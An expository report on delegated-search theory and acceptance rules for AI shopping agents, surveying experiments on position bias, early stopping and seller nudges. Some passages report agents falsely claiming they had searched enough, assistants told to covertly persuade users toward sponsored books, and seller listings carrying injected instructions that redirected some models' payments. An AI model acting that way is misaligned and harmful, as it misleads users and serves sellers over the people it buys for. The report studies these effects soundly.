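# Delegated search and acceptance rules for AI agents that choose among offers

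## The problem of accepting or refusing what an agent brings back

In delegated search, one party looks for options and another bears the consequences of the choice. For example, a head office relies on a division to find investment projects, and a regulator waits for firms to propose a merger. Economists have studied such arrangements since the late 1970s, and computer scientists have done so more recently. Delegated search also occurs when a person or firm uses an AI system to shop or procure. The system searches among sellers and brings back one offer, which the buyer accepts or refuses.

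An AI agent may not rank offers as the buyer would. It may prefer certain sellers or stop at the first tolerable offer, and a buyer who sees only the offer it brings back can't easily tell whether it searched well. If the buyer also can't pay the agent for choosing well, the only tool left is to announce in advance which offers the buyer will accept. The theory of delegated search is largely about how to set this acceptance rule.

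### An example with two offers

This example adapts one from the economist Eric Rasmusen's note *A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*. A firm sends an agent to buy a batch of laptops. Offer A is always available and is worth 10 to the firm, compared with not buying, and 9 to the agent. Offer B is worth 100 to the firm and 7 to the agent, but it exists only with probability 0.7, and only the agent learns whether it does.

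If the firm will accept any offer, the agent always proposes A, because it gets 9 from A and only 7 from B. The firm then gets 10. If the firm announces that it will refuse A, the agent proposes B whenever B exists and otherwise returns with nothing. The firm's expected payoff is then 0.7 × 100 = 70, seven times as much, even though it gives up the 10 from A when B doesn't exist.

| | B exists (probability 0.7) | Only A exists (probability 0.3) | Firm's expected gain |
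|---|---|---|---|
| Firm accepts anything | A, worth 10 | A, worth 10 | 10 |
| Firm refuses A | B, worth 100 | nothing, worth 0 | 70 |
| Firm sees every offer and picks | B, worth 100 | A, worth 10 | 73 |

Refusing A gives up 3, the difference between 73 and 70. Refusing is still worthwhile in this example if 100 times the probability of B exceeds 10, that is, if B exists more than one time in ten.

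### Terms

The *user* (economists say "principal") is the person or firm for whom the purchase is made and who sets the acceptance rule. The *agent* is the AI system that searches for offers and proposes one. An *offer* is a pair (v, u), where v is the user's gain over not buying and u is the agent's gain from having the offer chosen. If the user doesn't buy, both gain zero. The *permitted set* contains the offers that the user commits in advance to accept.

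Given a permitted set, the agent proposes whichever permitted offer has the highest u. Only the order of the u's matters for that choice, so u need not be money, or anything like a desire. It can be a commission that a seller pays to the agent's operator, or it can simply record which offer the agent would pick. (The sizes do start to matter once the agent has to decide whether to keep searching, or whether to hold out for something better.)

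A *threshold rule* r(u) is a permitted set that admits an offer with agent gain u only if v is at least r(u). A *flat threshold* demands the same minimum v whatever the agent gains. The laptop firm can get its 70 with any flat threshold above 10 and up to 100, such as 50, so it doesn't have to know offer A by name.

The *first-best* is what the user would get by seeing every offer the agent found and choosing among them. In the example, it is 73. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025), a reading list on the field, describes it as the benchmark in which the principal sees the value of every option in hindsight. *Commitment* is the user's ability to keep to the announced rule even when breaking it would benefit them in a particular case.

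By default, the rest of this report assumes that the user cares only about v. The economic model behind most of this theory, from Armstrong and Vickers's *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (2010), is more general. In the 2008 working paper of the same title, the principal's payoff is v + αu, where α is the weight on the agent's interests. One case with α = 1 could matter for commercial agents. If the user hires the agent for a fixed fee before the agent knows what is on sale, the agent's expected earnings from the sellers can come back to the user as a lower fee, so the user should write the rule as if u counted in full. In the laptop example, refusing A is still better under this assumption, yielding 0.7 × 107 = 74.9, compared with 19 for accepting anything.

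### What the user can check, and why pay is off the table

Once the agent has proposed an offer, the user can verify its characteristics but can't see how many other offers the agent had, what they were, or how much effort went into finding them. For verification, Armstrong and Vickers require only that the user and the agent know the same things about the offer at the moment of choice. If the outcome of the purchase is still uncertain, v and u stand for expected gains.

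Armstrong and Vickers assume that the user can also verify u. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) treats two cases, one in which the principal knows both gains and one in which the principal knows only their own. The second case looks more realistic for shopping, since a firm can check a laptop's price and memory but will rarely know what the seller pays the agent's operator. A flat threshold works in either case, but a threshold that varies with u requires the principal to know both gains.

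Armstrong and Vickers assume that paying the agent more for bringing B is impossible or not credible. They mention one possible reason, which is that an agent usually does several tasks at once, and a reward for the task one can measure may draw effort away from the tasks one can't. They take this from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), whose *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* starts from the puzzle of why employment contracts so often specify fixed wages. Hajiaghayi and Shin give the example of investors who rely on financial advisers whose contracts don't depend on the investors' returns.

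All of these writers had people and organisations in mind. There may be a more basic obstacle to paying an AI agent, since a user on a flat subscription has no bonus to offer and a model's choice among listings might not respond to one. Payment isn't ruled out in principle, though. The published version of Armstrong and Vickers's paper includes a variant in which the principal can pay the agent to choose a desirable project.

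### From one hidden state to a hidden list

The formal literature begins with Bengt Holmstrom's doctoral thesis and his paper *On The Theory of Delegation*. In Holmstrom's model, as Armstrong and Vickers summarise it, the decision is a single number d. What each value of d is worth to each side depends on a state of the world θ, which only the agent observes. The principal names a set of allowed values, usually an interval, and the agent picks its favourite. A firm that lets a travel agent book hotels below a nightly cap is in roughly this position, because the agent knows what a decent room costs in that city this week and the firm doesn't. Holmstrom showed that, if the allowed set is an interval, the principal should make it wider for an agent whose preferences are closer to its own. Economists call this the ally principle.

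Every value of d is feasible in that model, but the principal doesn't know which value is right and can't be sure even after seeing the agent's choice, because θ stays hidden. Shopping is mostly the opposite. The user can work out what an offer is worth after seeing it, but doesn't know whether the agent passed over something better. Armstrong and Vickers model this second situation. Both sides can see the chosen project's payoffs, but only a finite set of projects is feasible, and only the agent knows which ones.

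Merger control motivated their work. A firm chooses which merger to propose from a wider pool, and it chooses based on profit. An authority that approves every merger with positive total benefits may therefore see worse proposals than a stricter authority would, for the same reason that the laptop firm sees only A.

The two models also differ in what the agent can fake. Mallick and Teoman (2023) point out in *The Art of Waiting* that an agent in Holmstrom's setting can always act as it would in a different state. In project choice, the agent can conceal an offer but can't deliver one that doesn't exist.

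### Why a yes-or-no rule is enough

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that, under conditions given below, a user gains nothing from a procedure more elaborate than accepting or refusing a single offer, even when the agent knows more than the user. The user could, for example, demand a full report of everything the agent found, or promise to buy A only if B has sold out. Under those conditions, any such procedure can be replaced by one in which the agent proposes one offer and the user checks it against a fixed set of acceptable offers, with the same purchase in every case.

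A procedure, usually called a *mechanism*, consists of a set of messages the agent may send and a table that assigns to each message either an offer to buy or no purchase. The agent looks at what it has found and sends the message that serves it best. If the table assigns that message an offer the agent has not found, the offer cannot be bought, so the user gets 0 and the agent incurs a penalty. The proof also assumes that the agent can always return no offer, for a gain of 0.

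1. Go through every collection of offers that the agent might find, and note what the procedure ends up buying in each case. Put all of those offers into one set, R.
2. Replace the procedure with a simpler one. The agent proposes one offer. The user buys it if it is in R and buys nothing otherwise.
3. Take any particular collection of finds, and suppose that the old procedure led to the purchase of some offer, X. The agent can still get X by proposing it, because X is in R. (If the old procedure led to no purchase, the agent can propose nothing.)
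4. Check whether the agent could now do better with some other offer, Y. If Y is outside R, the user refuses it and the agent gets 0, which is no better than before. If Y is in R but the agent hasn't found it, the agent incurs the penalty. The remaining possibility is that the agent has found Y and Y is in R. In that case some message led to Y under the old procedure, and the agent was free to send that message this time too. It preferred the message that led to X. So Y is worth no more to the agent than X, and proposing X is still its best move.

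The purchases therefore match, whatever the agent finds. This also means that each set of finds is worth as much to the agent as before, so the agent has the same reasons to search longer or give up.

The promise to buy A only if B has sold out illustrates the lemma. The agent always reports that B has sold out, so the firm buys A. The set R contains only A, and the firm gets 10, as it would if it accepted whatever the agent brought back. Asking for a full list and promising to buy the best item on it fails in the same way, because the agent lists only A. Armstrong and Vickers give a shorter version of the argument. Under any decision rule the principal announces, some projects will go ahead if the agent makes the right report and others never will, so the agent picks its favourite from the first group.

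The result assumes that the rule is deterministic, so that a given message always leads to the same purchase, and that the user can verify only the offer the procedure selects. A user who can accept A at random some of the time, or who can inspect several offers side by side, may do better than any permitted set allows, as a later section discusses. Under these two assumptions, the user only has to choose which set of offers to permit, and Armstrong and Vickers show that the best set always takes the form of a threshold rule.

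### Keeping to the rule after a refusal

The firm's 70 depends on a promise that it will regret three times in ten. Suppose it has announced that it will refuse A, and the agent comes back with nothing. If the agent has acted on that announcement, B doesn't exist today, and the firm must choose between 0 and an offer worth 10. Refusing A was meant to influence the search, which is now over, so the firm would prefer to take A.

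An agent that expects the firm to relent has no reason to propose B. Even when B exists, the agent returns with nothing, waits for the firm to ask for A, and gets 9 instead of the 7 it would have got from B. The firm gets 10, but later than if it had never announced a rule. Armstrong and Vickers acknowledge this problem but, like most of the literature, assume that the principal can commit to its rule.

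Li (2023), in *Full Discretion is Inevitable*, drops that assumption. Each period, the principal announces a permitted set but can't commit to future sets. The agent either picks an available project from the set or stays silent, and silence leads to another period with a new set. If the agent is patient enough, the only equilibrium outcome is that the principal immediately permits everything and the agent takes its favourite. The agent is patient enough if it would always rather wait one period for the project it ranks one place higher than settle now. In the laptop example, if a period's delay multiplies the agent's gain by δ, the condition is 9δ > 7, or δ above about 0.78.

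The argument works backwards from the period in which the firm gives in and permits A. If the firm is sure to permit A next period, an agent that holds B will wait, so refusing A this period achieves nothing and the firm might as well permit it now. The same holds for the period before. The firm can avoid this unravelling only if it is never certain to give in, which means a long silence is always possible. But the longer the silence lasts, the surer the firm becomes that no offer it likes is coming, and at some point accepting A is better than waiting longer. Li assumes that every project might be the only feasible one, which is not true of B here. The argument still holds in this example because it needs only that A might be the only feasible project, which has probability 0.3.

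The firm can also commit to refusing A for a limited time. Li shows that a principal who commits to a schedule of permitted sets, starting strict and loosening slowly, can come as close as she likes to the first-best if she is patient herself. Suppose the agent has δ = 0.9 and the firm commits to refuse A for three rounds and accept it from the fourth. An agent that holds B then compares 7 from proposing B now with 9 × 0.9³, about 6.6, from waiting to propose A, so it proposes B straight away. When B doesn't exist, the firm still gets A, three rounds late. Two rounds of refusal would be too few, because 9 × 0.9² is about 7.3, which is more than 7.

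Mallick and Teoman are more optimistic about users who can't commit at all. The only change they make is that the agent makes a proposal each round and the user can only accept or reject it. In one equilibrium of this game, an agent that has B proposes it at once, while an agent that has only A waits to propose it until an agent with B would not have found the delay worthwhile. The agent with only A waits because a user who is offered A early concludes that the agent also has B, refuses A from then on, and expects B next. As the rounds become very short, the user's expected gain in the laptop example approaches about 72.3, compared with 70 from a fixed ban, because the user still buys A, only late.

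This result is less reassuring than it may seem. Mallick and Teoman show that such an equilibrium exists, but not that the two sides will reach it. Their result also requires a principal who cannot carry out a project unless the agent proposes it, whereas a shopper often can. Offer A is always on sale, so a firm that knows about it could order it without the agent's help as soon as it gave up on B, which brings back the temptation that undid the ban. Such a firm needs some other reason to keep refusing A. One possible reason, which economists have studied, is repeated dealings. A buyer who accepts A for today's laptops gives the agent a reason to hold back next month's B. Another possible reason is a purchasing system in which nobody can approve A after the fact.

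## What experiments show about how AI agents choose among offers

In the theory, u ranks offers in the order the agent would pick them. A user can't look up that ranking for an AI agent, but researchers can estimate it by giving a model the same choice many times and changing one thing at a time. If moving a laptop to the top of a page makes the model choose it more often, then position is part of u, even though it isn't part of v.

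The experiments concern two ways an agent can depart from the user's interest. *Seller favouritism* is a tendency to choose some sellers' offers for reasons other than the user's gain. *Early stopping* means ending the search when looking at another offer would still be expected to benefit the user on balance. Most of the experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so their percentages are dated.

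### Taking the first proposal

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which AI assistants buy for customers from AI agents that represent restaurants or contractors. Each assistant searches a directory, writes to businesses, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The customer's gain is V × F − P, where V is twice the average price of the items, F is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. Suppose a plate of flautas costs $11 on average, and a customer who asked for live music buys one for $10. The customer gains $12 if the restaurant has live music and loses $10 if it doesn't.

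The researchers varied order in two places. In the directory, they listed three identical businesses and changed only their positions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from all three positions at nearly equal rates. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, bought from the third-listed business 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

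The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more, and did so for every model. Assistants accepted the first proposal in 60 to 100% of cases and the third almost never. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal 100% of the time in some conditions. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 was buying from contractors, where it accepted the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the ratio in that GPT-4.1 result is only 4.5.

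The assistants could have waited for more proposals, because the market's "receive" action fetches later messages and an assistant can use it again before paying. Waiting would not have reduced the customer's gain, since the formula for that gain subtracts nothing for time or extra messages. An assistant therefore stops too early if a later proposal has any chance of being better. If all the proposals are equally good, though, taking the first does no harm, so the selection rates alone show that assistants tend to take the first proposal, but not that customers lose by it.

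Other results from the same market give some idea of how much this habit hurts customers. When the directory gave assistants only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers despite the habit. With an ordinary text search, lengthening the list from 3 businesses to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads assistants to talk to more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals may then arrive first. They didn't test this explanation separately, and they also suspect that the extra results confused some models.

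The selection rates would be the same whether an assistant pays as soon as one proposal arrives or collects three and always picks the oldest. Bansal and colleagues favour the first explanation, that assistants settle for the first acceptable offer. The difference matters when a user refuses the first offer, because only an assistant that collected all three has another ready.

Some evidence suggests that newer models still stop early. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents on sites that steer them towards particular products, and compares each purchase with one made in a matched version without steering. In all 50 episodes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the hardest tasks, it stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best available. This count covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often the model fails. Agents often said they had searched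 enough in both successful and failed episodes, so users can't learn much from that assurance.

*CAVEAT* also points out that stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable if the first results are an unbiased sample of what is on sale, but much less reasonable if the site decides what appears first. An agent with no preference among sellers will then still buy from whichever seller the site puts on page 1, so stopping early has much the same effect for the user as seller favouritism.

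A user's instructions may change how long an agent searches without making it any better at judging when to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that search for answers to factual questions. When the agents were allowed to answer without evidence, one of them, Qwen3-8B, stopped earlier, but whether it stopped had little to do with what it had found. When given a budget of steps, the agents stopped at the deadline. This is weak evidence about shopping, because the agents were mostly small models doing a different task.

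### Choosing from a full page

If an agent always takes the first offer, its utility u depends only on when an offer arrives, and its purchases don't show whether it prefers cheap hotels or familiar brands. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, therefore counts a model's choices as evidence of a preference only if the model doesn't always take the first offer. Experiments can also avoid the problem by showing the agent every offer at once, so that it chooses without having to search.

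In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied how agents choose using a mock online shop called ACES. The agent sees eight products in two rows of four and buys one for a typical person with no stated requirements. For each of eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers generated 500 random versions of the page by shuffling positions, varying prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and adding tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard model in which the chance of choosing a product is proportional to e^U. Each feature of the listing adds to U or subtracts from it. U is an estimate of this report's u.

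Each row of the table shows the effect of one change on a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The first three rows are the researchers' own figures, and the last is calculated from their coefficients with the same formula.

| Change to one listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
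| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

The "Sponsored" tag lowers U for all three models. But a seller who pays for sponsorship usually also gets a better position, and for each model the top row raises U by more than the tag lowers it.

These effects can also be measured in price. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to U, and each unit increase in the logarithm of price subtracts 1.623. A seller in the top row can therefore multiply its price by e^(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, before the advantage of that position is gone. The factor is about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and only 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among columns, GPT-4.1 favours the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth.

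A higher rating or an "Overall Pick" tag raises U but may also indicate quality, so a model that responds to it isn't obviously making a mistake. The researchers shuffled position at random, so it carried no information about quality. They also ran tests that had one right answer. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. When one instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. Larger gaps in price or rating produced fewer errors.

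Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce their position bias. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made price count for more and "Overall Pick" for less, but some position bias remained. It also remained when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain ranked list of product data, so page layout can't be the whole cause. The bias can change when a model is updated. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top.

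GPT-4.1 had a strong position bias in ACES but almost none in the Magentic Marketplace directory. One plausible explanation is that agents in ACES buy straight from the list, while assistants in Magentic Marketplace contact businesses and compare proposals before buying. If so, the bias depends on the order in which the agent sees complete offers.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents ABxLab, a test that covers many more models but smaller choices. Each of 17 models had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and put one product in the cart. In some trials, a short sentence, or *nudge*, such as "This product is a best seller!", appeared under one product's title. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and ten nudges. They repeated the tests with pairs whose ratings matched, and again after also making the prices match. In total,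 they ran more than 80,000 trials.

In the original pairs, ratings strongly influenced most models' choices. GPT-5 was 61.8 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it had the higher rating, and o4 Mini was 81.2 points more likely. When ratings matched, most models chose mainly on price. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product rose from 30.2 points to 93.2. When prices matched too, the nudge often determined the choice. Its effect on GPT-5 rose from 13.4 points to 53.3, and on GPT-4o from 30.7 to 62.1. These models seem to consider criteria in order, so a seller's sentence has the most influence when the offers are otherwise close.

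The effect of viewing order differed between models. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product it viewed by 88.8 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35.4 points less likely to choose the first product it viewed. In the matched pairs, most models that responded to order favoured the product they viewed second. A bias measured in one model on one website may not hold for another model or site.

Cherep and colleagues also gave the original pairs to 30 people. The effects on their choices were 4 points for order, 5 for rating, 9.4 for price and 9.9 for nudges, and only the nudge effect was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension. That is fair as an average across the four effects, but too strong for nudges. In the same pairs, the nudge effect was 7.7 points for o3, 8.5 for o4 Mini and 8.8 for GPT-5 Mini, all slightly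 below the human figure.

Stated preferences had a large effect. In a further test with six models, telling the agent that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of an expert's endorsement. But once the user had declared one priority, the models largely ignored everything else, even when that meant a poor trade-off. So a user can narrow the gap between u and v by describing what they want, but doing so may create a new gap.

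### Putting a price on a seller's sentence

A choice rate can't go above 100%, so if a model picks a product every time after the seller adds a sentence to the listing, the rate doesn't show whether the sentence was barely enough or far more than enough. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) avoids this problem by raising the price of the favoured product until the model stops choosing it.

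In one experiment, researchers start with two products that match on price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and add one sentence, the *cue*, to one of the listings. They ask the model which product it would recommend, then raise the price of the product with the cue in steps, up to 26%, and ask again at each step. The *price-equivalent* of the cue is the premium at which the model chooses that product half the time. If that point lies between two steps, they estimate it by drawing a straight line between the results on either side.

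Across the six pairs of headphones in the audit, GPT-4o chose the product with the cue "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" in all 144 trials at equal prices. Its share fell to half at a premium of 12.9%, which is between the 12% and 18% steps. For headphones priced at $129.99, that premium is about $17, so GPT-4o is about as likely to choose the headphones with the cue at $147 as the matching pair at $130. The two offers have about the same u, but their v differs by $17 if the cue tells the user nothing about quality.

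That last condition may not hold, since a best-seller may well be better. Buecheler and colleagues say that the price-equivalent of such a cue reflects both the information it gives and how it is presented. They also tested the effect of presentation alone by giving the same fact in two ways, with one listing saying that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product and the other that 1 out of 10 returns it. The positive wording was worth 22.3% on headphones, more than any of the sales claims.

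A sentence about a serial number printed on the housing also won almost every trial at equal prices but was worth only 2.0%, which shows why the price scale was needed. "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% on headphones but 1.9% on coffee machines, where "Recommended by coffee experts" was worth 21.6%.

The same claim of 10,000 customers offset a 13.4% higher price for Llama-3.3-70B but only a 1.8% higher price for Claude Sonnet. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the product at more than double the price, but this doesn't show that the claim had a strong effect, because price has little effect on Nova Micro's choices. When two products were identical except that one cost 10% more, it chose the more expensive one 44% of the time.

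The audit also had to account for *primacy bias*, a tendency to choose whichever option comes first. GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3% of trials, and in about 65% when the cue was weak. If the cue were always on the first product, a model that always chose the first option would appear to favor the cue no matter how much the price increased. The researchers therefore put the product with the cue first in exactly half the trials at every price, and also switched which of the two products carried the cue.

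Even with balancing, a model that always chooses the first option picks the product with the cue exactly half the time at every price, which looks like indifference. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option about 97% of the time, so the researchers dropped it from their comparisons between models. Even GPT-4o's 12.9% combines two different values, since the cue was worth 16.2% on the first product and 10.1% on the second.

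With no cue, first place was worth at most 3.2% of the price for models that respond strongly to price, and 14.0% for GPT-4o mini. These effects are far smaller than the one in ACES, which was equivalent to a doubling of price. The models differ, but the task probably explains much of the gap. The audit's products differed only in price, which made the choice easy for a model that responds to price, whereas the eight products in ACES differed in many ways.

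The $17 figure is rough because the audit used only six pairs of headphones, and the price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10.0% on one pair to more than 26% on another. Rewording the question changed the effects of the strongest cues by up to about 8 points. The audit dates from October 2026, but its most detailed results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The ranking of cues is more reliable than the percentages, but it too may not carry over to newer models.

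### An assistant with orders to promote

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, told the agent to favour a seller, which none of the experiments described so far had done. They tested the effect on 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read ebooks. Each person chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person who ignored sponsorship would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

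Some participants used a search page. The others talked to an assistant running on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. A participant's detection score is the share of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

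| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

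Putting sponsored books first had little effect, but instructing the assistant to persuade nearly tripled the share of people who chose one. Only 22.3% of that assistant's users reported noticing any bias. The labels and warning reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Hiding the intent made the assistant less persuasive but harder to detect. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences among the five models.

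It's less clear that people ended up worse off. After choosing, they could keep the book or take $1 instead, and about a third kept the book whichever system they had used. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and asked again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points among those who had faced a persuasive assistant. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they should have been about as good as the rest. The experiment therefore shows that an operator can redirect purchases, but it doesn't measure how much a user would lose if worse sellers paid for promotion.

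These participants made the final choice themselves, so the assistant had to change what they thought of the books. Its success was most strongly associated with playing down the unsponsored books, either by adding caveats or by describing them in a flat and cursory way. This is a problem for acceptance rules, because a user who relies on the agent's description may know less about the proposed offer than the agent does. To apply a minimum v, the user needs to work out v from the price, the specifications or another source that the agent doesn't write.

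### Who put the bias there

An operator can start or stop a bias immediately by rewriting its instructions to the model. The bias can also closely track payments from sellers, favouring one seller this month and another the next. A user who tested the agent in spring may therefore know little about how it chooses in autumn.

Training can bias a model even if no one intends it to. In ACES, all the models had the same prompt and saw the same fitness watches, yet Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. The difference must come from the models themselves. It doesn't necessarily mean that any of them chose wrongly, since the user had stated no preferences, but it matters to Fitbit's competitors. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) studies such preferences. In one case study, models chose among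 Amazon sellers of the same product, either unguided or with instructions to focus on price or delivery time. According to the paper, the results suggest that agents designed around users could counter algorithms like Amazon's BuyBox, which picks a seller on the platform's behalf.

Any seller who can edit a listing can try to bias the agent through its text, and the best-seller sentence is a mild example. In Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues also had businesses insert fake instructions to the buyer's assistant into their descriptions. These instructions often redirected all payments from GPT-4o and two small open models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted. Sellers can also use AI to rewrite their descriptions for AI buyers, in which case u depends partly on what competitors have recently written.

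A commercial agent's choices may depend on how its operator earns money. Allouah and colleagues note that OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, a way to buy products inside ChatGPT, in September 2025. Salvi and colleagues write that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI conversations. Both papers mention these developments as background, and their experiments don't measure what any operator earns from sellers or whether those earnings affect its rankings.

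The form of payment would matter if earnings did affect rankings. If the operator takes 5% of every sale, it earns $55 on a laptop priced at $1,100 and $50 on an identical one priced at $1,000, so the higher price raises u and lowers v. A fixed fee of $20 from every seller would leave the order of the offers unchanged, but it would give the operator a reason to prefer any purchase over none. If only some sellers pay the fee, the agent has a reason to favour them, whatever they charge. Payment for placement could affect the choice even if the model is given no information about it, because the agent may stop at the first acceptable offer.

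### After a refusal

In the laptop example, refusing offer A works because the agent then proposes B. An agent that stops at the first acceptable offer may never have looked for B. A strict rule helps with such an agent only if the agent resumes searching after a refusal, or searches longer from the start to satisfy the rule.

None of the shopping experiments described here tests this, because none lets the user refuse. The assistants in Magentic Marketplace pay for the proposal themselves. In ACES the agent buys from a single page, and an ABxLab trial ends when the agent puts something in the cart. Buecheler and colleagues ask for a one-word answer, "Left" or "Right". In the ebook experiment, the person chooses.

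The nearest evidence comes from AI agents that do research. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes a program that checks an agent's work from outside and can stop it from finishing. In one run, the program rejected a result that looked complete and made the agent try combinations it had skipped. The final answer was still to keep the baseline, the option the agent had started from. In another run, the agent tried to stop at a candidate barely distinguishable from the baseline, and the program made it keep searching. But these are two runs on a different kind of task, and the program sent the agent back to work as well as rejecting its results.

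When a customer rejects an offer without saying why, a shopping agent might contact new sellers, offer the same product again with a better sales pitch, or report that nothing suitable exists. Magentic Marketplace would be well suited to testing which it does, because its code is public and its designers made it easy to add new actions. A researcher could let the customer reject the first proposal and count how many new sellers the agent contacts.

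## Which offers to permit when the agent favours certain sellers

Refusing an offer is most useful when the agent already holds others, because it can then propose the next one without searching again. Armstrong and Vickers start with this case, in which the agent has finished collecting offers and its only fault is ranking them differently from the user. Gan and Li (2026) call this the canonical model of project selection in *Screening for Choice Sets*.

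The agent holds n offers, and the user knows only how likely each value of n is. Each offer is a separate draw of (v, u) from a distribution that the user knows. The gain v can be negative but u can't, because the agent would never propose an offer that made it worse off. As before, the agent proposes the permitted offer with the highest u, which can be thought of as a seller's commission.

### Why the best rule is a threshold

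Suppose a firm has decided to accept three in ten of the offers that carry a $20 commission and now has to choose which ones. The agent's behaviour depends on how often it holds a $20 offer that the firm will accept, because otherwise it has to fall back on a smaller commission. The firm's choice among $20 offers doesn't affect that behaviour as long as the agent holds an acceptable one equally often, since they are all worth the same to the agent. So the firm should accept the three in ten with the highest v.

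The same argument applies at every other commission, so the best permitted set always has the form "accept if v is at least r(u)". The argument holds even if the agent chooses partly at random, as long as the odds of each choice depend only on the u's.

### Where to set the threshold

An offer exactly on the threshold pays the agent a commission u and, if the user accepts it, gives the user a gain of r(u). Accepting or refusing it matters only when the agent would propose it, which is when the agent has no permitted offer with a larger commission. If the user refuses, the agent proposes its next-best permitted offer, or nothing if it has none.

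Suppose that this fallback is worth $40 on average. With a threshold of $30, the user accepts offers worth $31 when refusing them would bring $40. With a threshold of $50, the user turns away offers worth $49 to get $40. The best threshold is the point of indifference:

r(u) = the user's expected gain from the agent's next-best permitted offer, counting no purchase as zero.

An offer with no commission has no fallback below it, so r(0) = 0. To find the rest of the curve, compare the threshold at u with the threshold at a slightly larger commission. The agent has a few more possible fallbacks in the second case, namely the offers whose commissions lie between the two. If it holds one of these and the user would accept it, the agent proposes it instead of the old fallback. The threshold rises by the amount that this possibility adds to the user's expected gain. Armstrong and Vickers write this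 as an Euler equation, the standard condition for choosing a whole curve rather than a single number. For a user who cares only about v, it is

r′(u) = ζ × f(u) × [1 − G] × [V − r(u)]

- r′(u) is the slope of the threshold at u.
- f(u) measures how common offers with commission u are.
- 1 − G is the share of those offers that clear the threshold.
- V is the average v of the ones that clear it. The old fallback was worth r(u), so V − r(u) is the improvement.
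- ζ measures how much choice the agent has. If the number of offers follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, then ζ is simply m. (A Poisson number arises when offers turn up independently, so that finding one tells you nothing about how many others there are.) If the agent never holds more than one offer, ζ is zero.

If the agent holds exactly N offers, ζ is (N − 1)/x, where x is the chance that any one offer either carries a commission below u or fails the threshold. N − 1 is the number of other offers that could be the fallback, and dividing by x accounts for the requirement that none of them be a permitted offer with a larger commission.

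### What follows from the equation

If the agent sometimes has a choice of offers, the right-hand side is positive, so the threshold starts at zero and rises with u. The user refuses every offer that is worse than not buying and some that are better. To be accepted, an offer with a larger commission must give the user a larger gain. This holds even if high-commission sellers are better on average, because the slope is positive whatever the relation between u and v.

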